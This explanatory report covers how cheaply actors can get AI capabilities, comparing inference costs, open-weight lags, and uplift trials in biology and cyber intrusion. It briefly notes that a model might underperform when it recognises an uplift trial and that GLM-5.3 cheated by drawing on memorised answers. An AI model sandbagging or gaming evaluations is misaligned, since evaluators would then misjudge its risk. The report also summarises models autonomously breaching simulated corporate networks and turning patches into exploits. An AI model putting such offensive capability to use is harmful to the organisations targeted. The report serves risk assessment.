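Most people who want an AI capability pay for inference rather than train a model, and the price of inference has been falling too. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured how fast by calculating what it cost to run models on standard tests between April 2024 and late 2025. It multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest available price per token. This is better than comparing prices per token alone, because a reasoning model may have a low price per token but use a great many tokens.

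For the models that offered the best value, the price of reaching a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. At that rate, a job that cost $1,000 would cost between $1 and $8 three years later. On a test of difficult science questions, the price fell about 31-fold a year for high scores but only 1.7-fold for low ones. The programming results rest on only 21 prices and are so uncertain that the price may not have fallen at all.

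Some of the fall in prices comes from competition and cheaper chips. To isolate the effect of better software, the price study looked separately at open-weight models. Any hosting company can offer these, so their prices should stay close to the cost of running them. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, the study still found a gain of about threefold a year. Byrnes attributes most of this gain to distillation, because each improvement in the largest models lets developers make better small ones.

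Prices for closed models could fall further. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic kept about 85 cents of every dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 after paying to serve its customers. In September the company reduced the cost of a task on its Opus model by about 40% and said it had preserved its margins.

Customers who always want the newest model have seen no such savings. In the price study, the total cost of running the tests stayed level or rose over time because the newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. But someone who needs a fixed capability, such as a fraudster who wants convincing messages in twenty languages, pays less each year for the same result.

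### When somebody else has paid for the training

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody else has to pay to train a model with that capability. If software progress cut training costs tenfold each year, a $100 million training run would still cost $100,000 after three years. Downloading the weights takes an afternoon and avoids even that cost, as well as the cost of staff and failed experiments.

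The remaining cost is running the model. Karpathy's $73 for three hours is about $24 an hour for a server with eight H100 chips. Three such servers have enough memory to hold the weights of Kimi K3, one of the strongest open models, and would cost about $1,750 a day at that price. A criminal group could pay that for as long as a job took. It could also use a smaller model on a single server, or pay a hosting company by the token.

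Improving a downloaded model costs far less than making one. In 2025 DeepSeek reported that the computing needed to turn V3 into R1 cost $294,000, about a twentieth of the figure it gave for V3. Someone else with a copy of V3 could have attempted something similar for about the same computing cost, but they would also have needed researchers and training tasks like DeepSeek's.

The cost of training still keeps most actors from getting a capability that no developer has released. An actor who wants it must pay for a training run, steal the weights of a model that has it, or wait for a release. The wait may be short, because only one company needs to publish a good enough model. But actors who rely on downloads have no say in what developers release. If rising costs led companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek to keep their best models closed, actors without a training budget would be left with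 the last models these companies had published.

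## Does specialised knowledge still hold people back?

A developer with money and chips also needs people who know how to turn them into a good model. Someone who downloads a finished model doesn't need those people, but may want the model to supply expertise in another field, such as breaking into computer networks or growing viruses. The evidence about building AI is very different from the evidence about getting expert help from it.

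### The people who can build AI

Companies want the best researchers enough to pay them far more than the $350,000 a year a junior researcher earns at OpenAI or Anthropic. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Meta had offered a 24-year-old about $250 million over four years. Scher's estimate of perhaps tens of thousands of people covers the whole field, but a single project needs far fewer. DeepSeek's report on V3 lists about 200 contributors, some of whom labelled data or handled business matters.

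These salaries partly reflect the price of the chips, so they don't prove that few people could learn the work. Anthropic's compute bill is nearly $10 billion a quarter, so a researcher who made that compute 1% more productive would save the company almost $100 million in three months. A company with bills that large will pay a very high salary for someone only slightly better than the next candidate.

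Ordinary skill in AI development has become common. Stanford posts free online lectures from a course on building language models from scratch. Anyone can download PyTorch, the software that much of the industry uses to train models, and Andrej Karpathy's nanochat contains the code for every stage of making a small chatbot.

Some developers have even published records of what goes wrong, the sort of thing nuclear weapons designers had to learn from colleagues. In 2022 Meta released the logbook of the engineers who trained OPT-175B, a language model the size of GPT-3, on 992 chips. Over about two months, hardware failures forced them to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and replace more than 100 machines. When training became unstable, they went back to a saved version of the model and made smaller adjustments to the weights.

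A logbook from 992 chips is of limited use to someone running 100,000, and people can only practise at that scale if their employer owns such a cluster, so the shortage of chips also keeps the most advanced skills scarce. But newcomers do not need to have worked for the leaders. Researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the people behind DeepSeek's papers had studied and worked only in China. A country with good universities and enough chips can apparently train its own experts.

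### How much of the research can AI do?

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, rates them by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on each task, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 that length was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated it at up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks, and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

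Most of these tasks involve software and have answers that a program can check. METR also tried tasks that depend on judgement. When it asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated the test designs of newer models, such as Opus 5.5, as borderline acceptable, while those of models a year earlier had fallen clearly short.

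OpenAI's own figures show a similar pattern. *Research acceleration* estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents still struggle to plan experiments, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes people must put a lot of effort into correcting.

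In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam uses such figures to argue that METR's charts badly overstate what AI can do in real research. If a 27-hour result carried over to ordinary work, agents should finish nearly all four-hour tasks, but OpenAI's agents fail at more than half. Naam is right that tasks with checkable answers are easier than everyday research. However, the success rate of OpenAI's agents on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, so AI is also improving quickly at messier work.

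The best evidence on overall progress comes from METR's 11-week investigation of how Anthropic uses AI in its research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI. Human researchers remained in control and used the models mainly as assistants.

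Staff with access to the best internal model guessed in informal polls and interviews that it made them about 12 times as productive. Their guesses fit poorly with a doubling in the overall pace. They may have overestimated the effect, but a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other AI developers speed up. If Anthropic is right, it still has valuable knowledge that its rivals lack.

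These agents are also an expensive substitute for staff. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, or $600,000 over 250 working days, which is well above a junior researcher's salary. OpenAI does not pay list prices for its own models, but a newcomer would have to. Anthropic's staff were using models that nobody outside the company could buy.

Agents probably help most with copying what others have done. Reproducing a published method involves writing a lot of code and comparing the results with the published ones, and models do this kind of work well. A few competent engineers with agents can therefore do what recently took a larger team, which makes it easier to build a model that matches older ones. Choosing a new research direction still depends on people, and there is much less evidence that agents would let beginners run a frontier project.

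### How an uplift trial works

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the tools they already had. To measure it, researchers recruit people with similar backgrounds and divide them into groups at random. Everyone gets the same task, but only one group may use the AI. Someone who doesn't know who was in which group then assesses the results. Without random groups, the more able or more motivated people might choose to use AI, and the researchers would mistake their ability or motivation for an effect of the model.

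If 20 of 100 people succeed with AI and 10 of 100 succeed without it, the success rate is twice as high with AI. Some studies instead compare odds, which are successes divided by failures. Here the odds rise from 10/90 to 20/80, a factor of 2.25, so an odds ratio can make the benefit sound a little larger.

The result also depends on what the second group uses. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This was a small pilot, and it doesn't show how either group would have done without AI.

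A developer about to release a model may care most about how much danger it would add beyond that of models already public. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial meant to measure this. Novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using either an early version of Beam or Kimi K3, which is already public. Reflection acknowledges that the trial was too small for a statistically significant result and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

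### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

AI models already outperform experts on written tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested frontier models since 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, found that they first outperformed people with biology PhDs on open-ended questions in early 2024. By 2025, every frontier model AISI tested was better than experts at working out why an experiment had gone wrong. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that frontier models score about 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory work, compared with about 22% for experts.

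Novices can use some of this knowledge. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI got over 17% of computer-based biology tasks right, compared with about 5% for those who had only the internet. Their accuracy was somewhat more than three times as high, though the paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, which is a ratio of odds. On one test AI made no clear difference, possibly because everyone had received the key scientific paper and didn't need help finding it. AISI similarly found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus.

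The largest public trial of whether this help carries over to real laboratory work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. One group had the internet, and the other also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

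The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they used is not known to cause disease. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Only four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on some individual tasks. For example, 68.8% of them grew and maintained human cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.4. The plausible range is from 0.74, which would mean AI lowered the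 chance, to 2.62.

The table shows this trial alongside some others that *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists in its comparison of studies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Study | Participants | Type of work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Planning on paper | No significant uplift |
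| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory | No evidence of uplift |
| Pilot trial, 2025 | 10 people | Laboratory | AI group did better, but too few people to be sure |
| *LLM Novice Uplift*, 2026 | 57 novices | Computer-based tasks | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |

The last two studies used models of roughly the same generation, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. The age of the models therefore cannot explain why AI helped a lot with tasks done on a computer but little in the laboratory.

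Tacit knowledge explains part of the difference. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People probably learn to keep cells free of contamination, or to tell whether they look healthy, more easily by watching someone than by reading a model's description.

But tacit knowledge is only part of the explanation. Experts had expected growing cells to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the participants with only the internet managed it, and AI helped most with this task. Participants had much more trouble assembling DNA, where the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. An expert would have had a good chance of noticing these errors, but most novices did not know enough to question the answers. The errors were about facts that people can write down, so better models could avoid them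 without anyone learning a new manual skill.

The trial is also weaker evidence of safety than the headline result suggests. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. Because so few participants finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The participants did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, which makes their task easier than the real one, but they had only eight weeks and could not ask anyone for help.

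AISI is more positive about the value of AI in the laboratory. It says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no link between use and success. AISI's report gives few details of its studies, and the most motivated participants may have both used the model more and worked harder.

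The models in the Hong trial are now about a year and a half old. In November 2026, Reflection was in the early stages of laboratory trials of more capable models. Until such results appear, the evidence supports a modest benefit from mid-2025 models, but the effect of current models is unknown.

### Breaking into computer networks

In late 2023, AI models completed fewer than 9% of the cybersecurity tasks that AISI considered suitable for an apprentice. By 2025 the best completed about half of them, and one model finished a task that would normally require more than ten years of experience.

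AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into without human help. One, called The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company and takes 32 steps to complete. According to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model averaged 16.

The designers of that network had deliberately left a way in, but they did not do so in their hardest range, Zero Energy. They spent five months building it with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. They predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

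AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that both models had succeeded in every run they completed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

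A skilled security consultant would charge more than $168 for a day's work, and these models did original research to find a way through. But the conditions favoured them in several respects, which Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists:

- AISI tested the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions.
- A setup error let them reach internal systems from the start, though they had no login details.
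- Automatic protection software was running, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- AISI had turned off some of Windows' built-in protections, which worked badly in the simulation.
- The network was small, had no real users and did not rely on cloud services, as most companies now do.

The NCSC's Peter Haigh said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or avoid a capable security team. But Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, because many are poorly protected. Haigh also expects open models with similar abilities in 2027.

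Tests on real software and hardware suggest that the top specialists still have an advantage. The security company Irregular asks models to find unknown flaws in these products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, which Irregular calls elite.

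Attackers can often use flaws that are already known. When a software company publishes a fix, it also reveals what was wrong with the old version, and everyone who hasn't installed the fix is still exposed. Writing an exploit, a program or technique that takes advantage of a flaw, used to take a specialist. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that AI could turn published fixes into working exploits for about $1,000 each. The NCSC now advises organisations to install fixes within hours instead of days.

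### Where a model can replace the expert

Models have come closer to replacing experts in cybersecurity than in biology, mainly because they can do nearly all of the cybersecurity work themselves. A command works or fails within seconds, and the model can try again many times. In a laboratory, a person has to carry out the instructions, an attempt may take days, and a failed experiment can look the same whatever went wrong. AI research is somewhere in between. A program can test code immediately, but a developer has to pay for a large training run to find out whether a promising idea works in frontier models.

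For a network like Zero Energy, a model can replace most of an intruder's skill. The attacker still has to choose a target, usually find a way in from outside, and avoid being caught. AISI's test shows that the technical part no longer always needs an expert, but AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker with these other tasks, so the test gives no figure for uplift.

In laboratory biology, the mid-2025 models mostly helped people who could already do the work or learn it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) predicts that the benefit will vary with the user. A lone person gains information and advice but still has to do the physical work, while an organised group can combine that advice with its members' skills and equipment. The paper also cautions against directly comparing results from written tests and laboratory trials, since they measure different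 things.

The trials can't show what an unusually able or determined person would achieve. Hong and colleagues measured how AI changed the success rate in a group of volunteers, most of whom had no special aptitude for laboratory work. A real attack might need only one person to succeed, and that person could keep trying for years, as Aum Shinrikyo did. Researchers would need a far larger trial to estimate AI's effect on such rare people. The trials may also understate AI's effect because, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out, a model that recognises an uplift trial may give worse help than it could.

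Governments and other well-equipped groups already employ experts, so AI may improve their chances by a smaller factor than beginners'. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that a modest improvement could matter more for these groups, because they also have specialist staff, private data and advanced laboratories. Trials that recruit only beginners cannot measure that effect.

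## How far do freely available models lag behind the best?

A group that can't train or steal a powerful model can wait for someone to publish one. How long it waits depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models. Estimates since late 2025 range from under two months to about ten, mainly because researchers use different tests and calculate the lag differently.

### Looking back and looking forward

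Researchers measure the lag by taking the best open-weight model available, finding the earliest closed model that did as well on the same tests, and calculating the time between their release dates.

In early December 2026 the strongest open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The engineer Sebastian Raschka compared it with closed models on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. He used a fixed version because the company often changes the tests in its main index. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, K3.1 Pro did as well as Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days before it. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a stronger open model, and then it drops. By 3 December it had reached 93 days.

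None of this tells you when open models will match today's frontier, which takes a forecast. Suppose open models are *g* points behind on some scale, the leaders gain *f* points a year and the open models gain *o* points a year. Then

*lag = g / f*

*time to reach today's frontier = g / o*

If open models score 8 points below the leading models, and the leaders gain 16 points a year while open models gain 12, the lag is six months (the time since the leaders had the open models' current score), but the wait is eight months (the time open models need to reach the leaders' current score). The lag and the wait are equal only when both groups improve at the same rate.

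*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), estimated in July that Kimi K3 matched the frontier of 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's single scale combining many tests. But Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April, was an unusually large step up. Depending on the trend used, scaling01 expected Chinese models to match it between December 2026 and March 2027, 8.6 to 11 months after its release.

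### The main measurements

Several of the results below come from the list in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Two come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government. CAISI (2026) covers DeepSeek V4 Pro, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the model that was probably the best open one in June. The British study is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

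| Date | Source | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General index, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro on public and private tests | About 8 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 on public and private tests | About 6 months overall, 4 in cybersecurity |
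| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 on cybersecurity tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 on a cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka, in HeadTopics | Kimi K3.1 Pro on a fixed general index | 3 months |

Epoch AI's general figures are low partly because it can count an open model as having caught up even when that model is probably worse. Test scores are noisy, so Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random samples of the results, and the open model only has to beat the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher score, the lag for early 2026 rose from four months to six.

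The increase from three months to four is also weak evidence that open models fell further behind. The 2025 estimate was 3.5 months before rounding, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and Epoch AI calculated it slightly differently from the other estimate.

### Why the results disagree

CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the model's chance of solving the task is

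*p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))*

It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, and rescales the abilities so that a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

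On CAISI's tests, the closest match for V4 Pro was GPT-5, which was about eight months older. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked as good as models only two months older. CAISI had committed to its tests before it saw any results, and some of them are not public.

Open models lag further behind on private tests than on public ones. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public collection of real programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Across a wider range of tests in 2026, open models were roughly four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

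The most likely reason is that developers of open models train harder for the public tests, or fail to keep the answers out of their training data. When the security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in open-source code, the model drew on memorised code in about 80% of the successful runs examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so memorisation affects both kinds of model, though perhaps not equally. Some public tests have also become too easy to separate the models. GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 both scored above 95% on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests.

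Private tests can exaggerate the lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through third-party hosting companies, whose software may have faults that lower the scores. CAISI ran the models itself and checked its set-up by reproducing some of the developers' results, so its findings are more reliable on this point.

The measured lag also depends on which skills are tested. scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 was only about 1.5 months behind on the main Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. Moonshot's published results had focused on similar skills. Epoch AI found that open models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

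These figures leave out models the leading companies have not released. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the public had no model of about the same strength until Fable 5 in June. If researchers counted from when a capability first existed inside a company, the lag at that level would be about 15 weeks longer.

Chinese developers sometimes hold back weights too. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The research firm RedMonk finds that such delays are generally getting longer, increasingly for commercial reasons, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*.

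### The British study of cybersecurity

AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, attacking websites and breaking codes. It rated 18 as suitable for a technical person without security training, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

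GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also ran the models on The Last Ones, its simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Each model made ten attempts with a limit of 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. On average it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not a frontier model in cybersecurity even then.

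AISI gives the network results less weight because they come from only a few simulations. It also couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

The open models were much cheaper, at the developers' list prices:

| Model | Cost of a 100-million-token run |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 | $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.19 |

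On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times on the network for the price of one run with Opus. Repeated runs would help with a task the model sometimes gets right, but much less with one where it always gets stuck at the same point.

AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it did not tune its set-up to get their best performance. Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. When V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, AISI asked again.

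The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before the large jump in cyber ability in April 2026, and AISI warned that its result could not predict how quickly open models would repeat that jump. Later results were mixed. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July, it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview first did so, but by then the best closed models succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so for 20 flaws on average.

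GLM-5.3 followed in August. It built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's version of the Chrome test, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). The lag on this skill was about four months. Irregular's more varied attack scenarios suggest a longer lag. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13, and Irregular had first seen similar progress from closed models with GPT-5.2, which came out eight months earlier. Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 seems a reasonable summary, because an open model can match closed models on one dangerous skill well before it matches them on the rest.

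In April, the safety research company Lyptus found a similar lag of 5.7 months, using 291 cyber tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the length of the tasks the best models could complete had also been doubling every 5.7 months. So open models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models.

### Models for a home computer

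The best open models need a server with data-centre chips, and a cloud company that rents one out might notice what a customer is doing. Nobody can watch a model on a home computer in the same way. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

Epoch AI had not published an update by late November 2026. The nearest substitute is a September report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, which used the Artificial Analysis index. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, published by Tom's Hardware, gives the scores. The best open model that fitted on one server scored 52.6, about 10 points below the top score. The best that fitted on a single chip scored 40, about 23 points below. These gaps don't convert easily into months, and the single chip need not be a consumer chip. One model that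 Tom's Hardware mentions needs 180 gigabytes of memory, far more than a gaming card has.

The one-year figure may still be roughly right, but it is too old to rely on. The strongest open models have grown much larger since DeepSeek-R1, which makes them even harder to run on home computers. But developers have also kept improving small models, partly through distillation, and nobody has measured how far those improvements offset the growth in size of the strongest models.

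### Is the gap closing?

The evidence is mixed on whether open models are catching up with the best. On the Artificial Analysis index, the lag fell from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to 2.2 months for V4 Pro in 2026, according to yaroslavvb in *How far behind is open-source AI?* Raschka's release-day figures start earlier and show no clear trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95 and K3.1 Pro was 64. Amazon's Ergo, released in December 2026, was 175 days behind, so the short lags are limited to a few leading developers and don't hold for open models in general.

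Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, found that the gap shrank from 8 percentage points in January 2024 to almost nothing in February 2025, after the release of R1, then widened to 3.3 points by July 2026, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*.

Mozilla's September report also used METR's data on the length of task that models can complete. It put open models 4.4 months behind, but estimated that their task length was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. That now looks unlikely, because the task length of the best public models is doubling every 3.6 months in METR's newer tests. Other trends give conflicting answers. In scaling01's extrapolations, Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027 on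 the Artificial Analysis index, but never on Epoch AI's.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) make the bolder claim that the time open models take to catch up halves with each era of language models. They identify three eras: early scaling, reasoning models from September 2024, and agents from late 2025. Each began when a leading company made a breakthrough that others then worked out how to copy. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first reasoning model. In the era of agents, they took 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2.

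Cloutier and colleagues compare only three eras, and they chose where each one starts and which tests represent it. The lag also fell by much less than half, from 8.5 months to 6. More importantly, they measure how long freely available models take to match the first model of an era, and by then the leading developers have released newer ones. GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 in June 2026, a week after Anthropic released Fable 5.

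The leaders have also been releasing models faster. The average interval between their releases fell from 213 days in the first era to 120 in the reasoning era and 51 in the era of agents. Open models therefore needed about two release intervals to catch up in the reasoning era, and about three or more in the era of agents. The shorter delay does not show that open models are getting closer to the frontier, although each release may now be a smaller step.

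Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge another weakness. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their tests, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work.

### Why open models stay close but behind

Many companies that publish strong models have around a tenth of the leaders' compute. Epoch AI asked whether greater efficiency could make up for this. Efficiency gains that help everyone equally leave the gap unchanged, so these companies need gains that help them more.

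Companies behind the leaders could try to catch up by inventing better methods. DeepSeek has produced several, and a company with small training runs can more easily risk one on an unproven idea because a failure costs less. But the leaders also have excellent researchers and can run many more experiments. Modern language models, the scaling laws that guide their training, and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. Copying the leaders' methods probably isn't enough either, and distillation narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

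A rough calculation shows why such a large handicap might cost only a few months. If both sides have equally good software,

*lag in years = log(compute handicap) / log(yearly growth in effective compute)*

where effective compute is the actual compute multiplied by the gains from better software. The compute in frontier training runs has grown about threefold a year, judging by the trends in spending and chip prices. If software progress is tenfold, effective compute grows 30-fold a year, and a tenfold handicap costs about eight months. If distillation reduces the handicap to threefold, the lag falls to about four months. These results are close to the measured lags, though the inputs are so uncertain that the match may be partly luck.

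The formula also shows how the lag can shrink without open models becoming more competitive. If effective compute grew 100-fold a year, the same threefold handicap in effective compute would put open models just under three months behind.

Epoch AI guesses that the lag has stayed roughly constant because the compute gap has too. The lag could grow as American companies finish much larger data centres and use their best models to speed up their own research. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may already be growing. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes another possible advantage for closed developers, which may be able to train their models directly on feedback from users. An open model's developer gets no such feedback from people who download the model and run it privately.

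Rented and smuggled chips ease China's shortage, and the country may eventually make enough good chips of its own. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is less sure about later years.

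## What else is needed to turn a model into a military or weapons capability?

Strong open models trail the best closed ones by months, so armies, criminals and terrorists can expect to get each new capability soon after it first appears. They may still be unable to do much with it. Growing a virus also requires a laboratory, flying a drone requires the aircraft itself, and a large organisation can own a technology for years before it learns to use it well. Scholars of military technology studied these problems long before modern AI, but their theories fit some uses of a model much better than others.

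### Adoption-capacity theory

The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. It was the best in the world at using battleships, and at first it wanted aircraft mainly as spotters for them. The American and Japanese navies treated the carrier as a mobile airfield, which changed naval warfare. According to Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves*, all three navies had similar opportunities in aviation between the wars, but the British were slower to adapt their command structure and doctrine (official ideas about how to fight).

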